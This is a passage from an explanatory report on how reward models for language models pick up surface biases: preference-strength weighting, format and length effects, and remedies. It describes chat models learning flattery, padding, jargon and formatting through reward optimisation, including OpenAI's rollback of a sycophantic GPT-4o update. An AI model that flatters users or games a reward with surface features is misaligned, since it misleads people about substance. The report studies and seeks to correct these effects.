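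Wang and colleagues average only the three most similar grades, which protects against this because it would keep the three +1s. But it would also discard the grade of a lone fact-checker. If one rater finds the error and gives the correct answer +3 while three others give it −1, the procedure keeps the three −1s and the polished answer wins. Overall, this filtering improved the benchmark results. Their scaled model's Chat-Hard score fell from 85.7% to 84.2% when they put the widely disputed pairs back, and to 82.2% when they also used every rater's grade.

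Most datasets don't record how strongly people preferred one response over another, so some researchers estimate strength with a model. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. They defined a pair's strength as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score, averaged across the models. For about a quarter of the training pairs in HH-RLHF, this average was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher on average even after training on the human label.

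In one such pair, someone asked how to study efficiently for a test. The rater apparently preferred "That's a tough one" to a paragraph of advice, and the models' estimate of the preference strength was −5.86. The researchers' method can reverse labels like this one or reduce confidence in them. It can also use the estimated strength as a margin.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) checked its strength estimates by comparing human labels with GPT-4's choices on separate validation data. The two agreed on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest estimated strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero and 16.4% in the lowest group. Yet training only on the strongest tenth of the data didn't produce the best reward model. The model quickly fitted those pairs but got worse on new ones, a sign of overfitting. Adding a margin on strong pairs alone brought only minor gains,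 because the reward gaps in those pairs were already large.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, go further and discard the pairs with small estimated gaps. They reason that a single label treats the winner as certain, which is nearly true if 95% of raters would agree but misleading if only 55% would. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Its choices matched the human labels 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, and less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest. Reward models trained on the selected pairs also led to better chat models, as judged by GPT-4.

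This kind of selection could preserve a bias already in the first reward model. Suppose that model gives 1 point for correctness and 1.5 for formatting, and the data contain equal numbers of four kinds of pair.

| Difference between the responses | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| One is correct and formatted, the other neither | 2.5 |
| Only formatting differs | 1.5 |
| Only correctness differs | 1.0 |
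| One is correct, the other formatted | 0.5 |

Keeping the half with the largest gaps removes every pair in which a correct answer could beat a wrong one without also being better formatted. Even if the first model weighted correctness and formatting equally, pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is better formatted would have a gap of zero and be removed first. Those pairs would best teach a reward model to distinguish correctness from formatting.

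GPT-4's agreement is only a partial check on this, because presentation can mislead GPT-4 too. When Zeng and colleagues simply asked it to pick the better response, it was right on 93.5% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the adversarial ones.

### Thumbs up and the GPT-4o rollback

Voluntary feedback may also select for strong feelings. Chatbot users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and most developers would expect people with no strong feelings to click less often. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

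OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable responses, and OpenAI thinks it probably amplified the shift. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release were mostly encouraging. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the model and later called that decision wrong.

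Neither statement mentions how strongly users felt or which users chose to click, so any link to strength of preference is an inference, though a possible one. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users mildly dislike a flattering response and 300 love it. If 1% of the first group click thumbs-down and 10% of the second click thumbs-up, the developer receives 7 negative votes and 30 positive ones. Approval appears to be 81%, although 70% of users disliked the response. The difference in click rates gives strong preferences more weight, as the grade does in the scaled loss.

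Voluntary feedback could equally favour substance. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a user who discovers a false date may be far more likely to click than one who enjoyed the layout. A developer could find out which effect is larger by asking a random sample of users to rate a response and comparing their ratings with the voluntary ones.

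## How optimisation enlarges surface biases and what reduces them

A reward model affects users only through how developers use its scores. Suppose two responses differ only in formatting, and raters choose the formatted one 60% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a score gap of about 0.41. A system that always picks the higher-scoring response will pick the formatted one every time, even though raters chose the plain one 40% of the time.

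Formatting is also easy for a model to produce. If a chat model uses lists in 30% of its responses and gets the February date right in 5%, four attempts will include at least one list 76% of the time, but at least one correct date only 19% of the time. Choosing the best of four could therefore raise the share of responses with lists by 46 percentage points and the share with the correct date by at most 14, even if the reward model always identified the correct date.

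### From a few biased pairs to a habit

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) followed format preferences through each stage of training. They began with about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where winning responses averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. People also tended to choose responses with bold type, lists, exclamation marks or an agreeable opening such as "Sure". In a separate collection, GPT-4's choices typically leaned further the same way, with chosen responses averaging 325 words and rejected ones 239. GPT-4 also favoured emoji and links, which people did not. As with other arena votes, these associations don't show that the formatting caused the wins.

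To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers took responses that had a particular format and removed only that format. For each format, they made 200 pairs of responses with and without it, and ran them through several models that judge responses. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Bold type | Lists | Emoji |
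|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 |

OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that its developers trained further to remove several other biases. The extra training weakened the preference for bold type but strengthened the preference for lists, so correcting known biases can make another one worse.

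Zhang and colleagues then tested how little data it takes to create a format bias. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by AI, and deleted every example with the format being tested. They then added a few pairs that differed only in formatting, always marking the formatted version as the winner, and trained reward models on the result. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the version with a list won 77.5% of test pairs, up from 51%. For bold type, the share rose from 57.5% to 66% when biased pairs made up 0.35% of the data, and to 88% when they made up 0.7%.

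The cleaned data contained no examples in which a formatted response lost, so nothing counteracted the added pairs. The same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect in an ordinary dataset. Still, the steep rise for bold type suggests why the grades matter, since the scaled loss could count a small group of pairs that differed only in formatting as if there were three times as many, if raters gave them their highest grades.

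In best-of-n selection, a chat model writes several responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With a reward model biased towards bold type and lists, increasing the number of candidates raised the share of chosen responses with bold type from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained on the cleaned data.

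Training the chat model had a larger effect. The researchers used the doubly biased reward model to train a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold type. They did this in three ways: one round of DPO, three rounds of DPO with the model writing new responses for each round, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new responses throughout training.

| Training | Responses with bold type | Responses with lists | School maths problems solved | Programming problems solved |
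|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 27.0% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| One round of DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 73.6% | 64.0% |

The single round and the three rounds used the same total number of requests, so more data doesn't explain the difference. A likelier cause is that the model is trained on its own responses, so the more often it uses bold type, the more chances there are to reward it. For each request, the researchers sampled five responses and paired the best with the worst. If 0.4% of responses have bold type, and it appears independently in each, only about 2% of requests will produce at least one bold response. Once the share reaches 4.2%, about 19% will.

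Maths and programming scores changed far less than formatting did, which fits the idea that formatting is easier to improve than content. The models did improve a lot on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares their answers to general requests with a fixed set of answers. After three rounds of DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Some of that gain may be real, but the adjustment doesn't cover bold type, which GPT-4 also favours.

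Formatting also spread without the planted bias. Other researchers had trained the same starting model by repeated DPO, with a reward model built from a larger collection of ordinary preferences. The resulting model used bold type in 41.5% of its responses.

### When a reward model is more superficial than people

People may find lists useful, so a model that prefers them in more than half of otherwise identical pairs isn't necessarily wrong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore had people judge the same pairs as the models. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones).

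The researchers collected 100 questions for each feature and had GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to increase the feature, and rewrote the result again to reduce it. Any rewrite can change the wording in unintended ways, so the researchers compared the two rewrites, which should have a similar share of those changes, and didn't use the original answer. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness because those questions required expertise.

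Four reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, against 20.9% for people. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. They chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, reward models slightly less often, and chat models acting as judges in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

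This is some of the best evidence on the direction claim, because the researchers changed one feature at a time. People usually liked added structure and disliked added length. Longer responses tend to win arena votes, but they often contain more of what the user wanted, whereas GPT-4o was told to lengthen these answers and change nothing else. It isn't clear exactly how GPT-4o made the less structured versions, because the paper prints the prompt for removing sycophancy where the one for removing structure should be.

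Individual verdicts were also unreliable. The published agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs that had a clear majority. Tossing coins, with no ties, would have produced agreement on about 22. The overall lean against longer answers is still unlikely to be chance, but some of the disagreements between people and models on particular pairs must be due to noise in the human votes.

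A reward model can learn to score padded responses higher even when no rater prefers padding, just as a regression on arena votes can attribute the effect of thoroughness to length. If longer responses win 80% of comparisons only because they cover more, a reward model that can measure length but not coverage will learn to score longer responses about 1.4 points higher. It will then give padded responses the same advantage.

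Bharadwaj and colleagues found biases in the reward models' training data that could have had this effect. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated with the reward model's choices at 0.36 on average and with people's choices at −0.12. Different people labelled the training data and judged the test pairs, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

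### Separate questions and more careful checking

Developers can intervene earliest in the rating task, by asking about correctness, completeness and style separately. A rater who likes the layout can then record that under style rather than in the overall verdict. UltraFeedback had an AI judge score instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, then averaged the scores. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in that dataset than in those based on one general judgment, and suggest that the separate questions may explain the difference. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities, showed almost no preference for or against lists and emoji but still chose the response with bold type in 98% of pairs.

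This evidence is indirect, because the datasets also contained different responses and the judge was an AI. The halo effect could still link the separate scores if people gave them. Asking raters to look for errors before giving an overall verdict may help, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, but every extra question takes time. The developer also has to decide how much the answer to each question should count, which is easy to get wrong when a request calls for a table.

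Giving raters more time and access to sources addresses a different problem, which is that they can't penalise errors they haven't found. In the small search experiment described earlier, search results had mixed effects on accuracy and doubled the time people took. At that rate, a fixed budget would pay for half as many comparisons.

A quicker option would be to check only the pairs graded "much better", where mistakes do the most harm in strength-weighted training. If a fifth of pairs received that grade, doubling the time spent on them would add 20% to the total rating time. But this would miss cases where a rater overlooked a serious error and recorded only a slight preference.

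### Ranking strength without trusting the numbers

Other remedies try to measure preference strength more reliably. In ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues rank preferences from strongest to weakest within groups, such as one rater's judgments, because raters use grades differently. They then train the reward model so that its score gaps follow the same order.

They calculate how well the gaps fit a ranking by filling one place at a time. The probability that a comparison with gap s takes the next place is

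e^s / (sum of e^s over everything not yet ranked)

A dummy entry with a gap of zero is always ranked last. This pushes every real gap above zero, so the model also learns which response won. Suppose a rater grades the February pair "much better" and another pair "slightly better". If the model's gaps are 2 and 1, the correct ranking has a probability of about 0.49. If the gaps are swapped, the probability falls to 0.22, so training pushes the scores towards the first arrangement. With one comparison in a group, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

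Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair, and repeated each test 30 times. When they ranked pairs by how far the four people agreed, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than an ordinary one on RewardBench 2, and it matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. When they used raters' statements that a preference was slight or clear, the gain was only 0.6 points and could have been due to chance. Using response times didn't help.

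The signal that worked best also requires the most labelling, since every pair needs several judgments. The method also discards ties. If someone gives their highest grades to responses with headings, those comparisons will still top that person's ranking.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* replaces grades with a judge's decision about which of two preferences is stronger. Training then minimises

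−log σ(gap of the stronger preference − gap of the weaker one)

If the model currently gives the weaker preference a gap of 0.8, the stronger one needs a gap above 0.8 before its penalty drops below the penalty for a coin toss. The formula treats the 0.8 as fixed during the update because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by reversing the weaker preference, contradicting the judge.

The researchers trained a small Llama model this way and had a larger reward model, UltraRM, compare its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO. The new model won 62.4% of the time. A model that used the dataset's numerical score differences as margins won 61.3%, so the comparisons worked about as well as the scores they came from. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini made the comparisons itself, and the advantage was larger (62.2% against 56.9%).

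Neither test used human judgments of which preferences were stronger. To make each judgment, a person would have to consider four responses at once, possibly on two unrelated subjects, and the researchers used twice as many judgments as there were preferences. The choice of which preferences to compare also matters. When every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, the model predicted almost 80% of held-out choices correctly, up from 71%, but wrote worse responses than when the pairing was random. The researchers suspect that it had fitted too many weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

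### Taking format and length out of the score

A developer can also correct the reward model instead of the raters' judgments. Zhang and colleagues adapted a method first developed to correct for length. Their reward model produces a quality score and a format score, and training makes the sum of the two predict the raters' choices. A penalty also pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with a count of formatting features, such as bold words, and the format score towards a high correlation with it. The developer can then discard the format score.

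After the correction, the version with bold type won 50.5% of test pairs, down from 89%, and the version with a list won 53%, down from 92.5%. Accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed in three categories and rose from 85.1% to 89.7% in reasoning. Deleting every pair that contained either format was simpler and also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data, and accuracy fell in all four categories.

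The correction can lower accuracy when a format is rare. Fewer than 2% of responses had bold type, and many training batches contained none, so those batches gave no usable correlation. Correcting for bold type at first lowered accuracy on Chat-Hard, the category with attractive wrong answers, from 71.4% to 63.3%. Accuracy rose to 72.5% after the researchers grouped together the pairs that contained bold type.

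A more basic problem is that the correction, like style control, also removes credit for formatting that helps. This loss can't show up in the accuracy figures, because the researchers removed the test pairs in which only one response had the format.

Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added examples that train a reward model to penalise a feature. They took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing response, and kept the original winner. Between 500 and 1,000 of these pairs per feature were enough to change the models' choices. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.7 percentage points for vagueness, 17.0 for jargon and 3.4 for length, though the drop for length could be due to chance.

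For structure and sycophancy, disagreement rose by 4.7 and 3.8 points. These changes could also be due to chance, but they have a plausible explanation. The answer with the feature lost in every added example, yet people had liked structure about as much as the models did, so the training corrected a preference that wasn't a mistake. Any remedy that involves deciding in advance which features are superficial carries this risk. Combining the examples for length, jargon and vagueness reduced how often the models chose the longer answer from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above people's 33.7%, and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%.

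Length needs separate treatment in DPO because DPO scores a response by adding up how much training has raised the log-probability of each token. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.01, a response of 100 tokens gains 1 point and a response of 500 tokens gains 5. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives both responses the same average gain, 0.01.

Khorasani and colleagues combine this division with raters' grades and an adjustment for the request. Their training objective uses the quantity

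(scaled difference in average token score − grade) / q

where q is a number between 0.5 and 2 that a small network predicts from the request. A larger q makes the training less sensitive to small shortfalls from the target gap. To fit this network, they first train five preliminary chat models, each on four fifths of the requests. They then check how far each model's score gaps fall short of the grades on the remaining fifth. Requests with large shortfalls tend to get a higher q. The shortfalls may reflect unclear requests or disagreement among raters, but they could also be errors of the preliminary models.

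With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method beat ordinary DPO on 65.3% of 800 test requests, and its responses were 3.6% shorter on average. On another 400 requests, it won 68.0% with responses 1.5% shorter. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it won about 62% on both sets, and its responses were about as long as DPO's.

A control suggests that the division by length does not explain the shorter responses. When Khorasani and colleagues kept the division and the grades but fixed q at 1, the 8-billion-parameter model's responses were only 0.8% shorter than DPO's on the 800 requests. On AlpacaEval they were 11% longer than DPO's, while the full method's were 4% shorter. Length normalisation removes one incentive to write more, but the model can still learn from the data that raters prefer longer answers.

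The judge for these wins was a newer Skywork reward model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, earlier Skywork models were among those that favoured longer and more jargon-filled answers. If the newer model also favours length, the shorter responses won despite that bias. They could still have won because of headings or lists, which the researchers didn't count. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the full method's length-adjusted win rate was 21.6%, compared with 16.4% for DPO. The gain is therefore less likely to depend on one judge's biases, but no people compared the responses.

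The method also requires much more training. For the larger model, it took more than eight times as many updates as ordinary DPO: 1,133 for the five preliminary models and 150 for the final one. A developer can reuse the preliminary models for other experiments on the same data, and the finished model needs no extra compute to run. Any correction for length also risks shortening answers for people who want more detail, as many PRISM participants did.

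### Length with and without the grades

Both papers on margins also allow a comparison of response length, a surface feature, with and without strength weighting on the same data, although neither was designed to test for bias. In the table, 100 is the average length of responses from a chat model trained by ordinary DPO.

| Training data and model | Source of strength | Test requests | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
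|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion parameters | Raters | HelpSteer3 | 109 | – |
| HelpSteer3, 8 billion | Raters | HelpSteer3 | 100 | – |
| HelpSteer3, 8 billion | Raters | AlpacaEval | 109 | – |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | Raters | HelpSteer2 | 102 | – |
| UltraFeedback, 3 billion | AI scores | AlpacaEval | 106 | 102 |
| 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, 3 billion | AI scores | AlpacaEval | 104 | 101 |

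The margin loss made responses longer in most of these tests, by up to 9%, while the scaled loss made little difference. The rows based on raters' grades come from one training run for each method, so some of the variation may be chance. The UltraFeedback results average six runs, and the 6% increase is well outside their margin of error. In Wang and colleagues' earlier test on HelpSteer2-Preference, both losses changed the average length by less than 1%.

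Even a reliable increase in length wouldn't show that the strongest preferences were for longer responses. A margin requires a wider gap whatever the raters cared about, and in DPO many small changes across a long response can add up to a wide gap. Training with a fixed margin of 1 for every UltraFeedback pair made responses only about 1% longer, which suggests that something about the varying margins mattered, though their average may not have been 1. The extra length could also have been useful detail.

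Chat-Hard roughly tests whether the weighting made models more susceptible to attractive wrong answers. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, the margin loss scored slightly lower than ordinary DPO after training on the full UltraFeedback data (63.3% against 64.5%) and slightly higher with the 5,000 pairs (63.9% against 62.2%). The scaled loss scored 64.1% on the full data and 62.2% with the 5,000 pairs. The preference strengths used for the weighting came from AI scores, so they are weak evidence of what people feel strongly about.

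A more direct experiment would train three reward models on the same human comparisons, one without the grades, one with them, and one with the grades shuffled among the pairs. It would then test all three on counterfactual pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. If only the real grades increased the preference for padding or lists, the cause would be which responses people had graded highly, not the wider margins or larger weights themselves.
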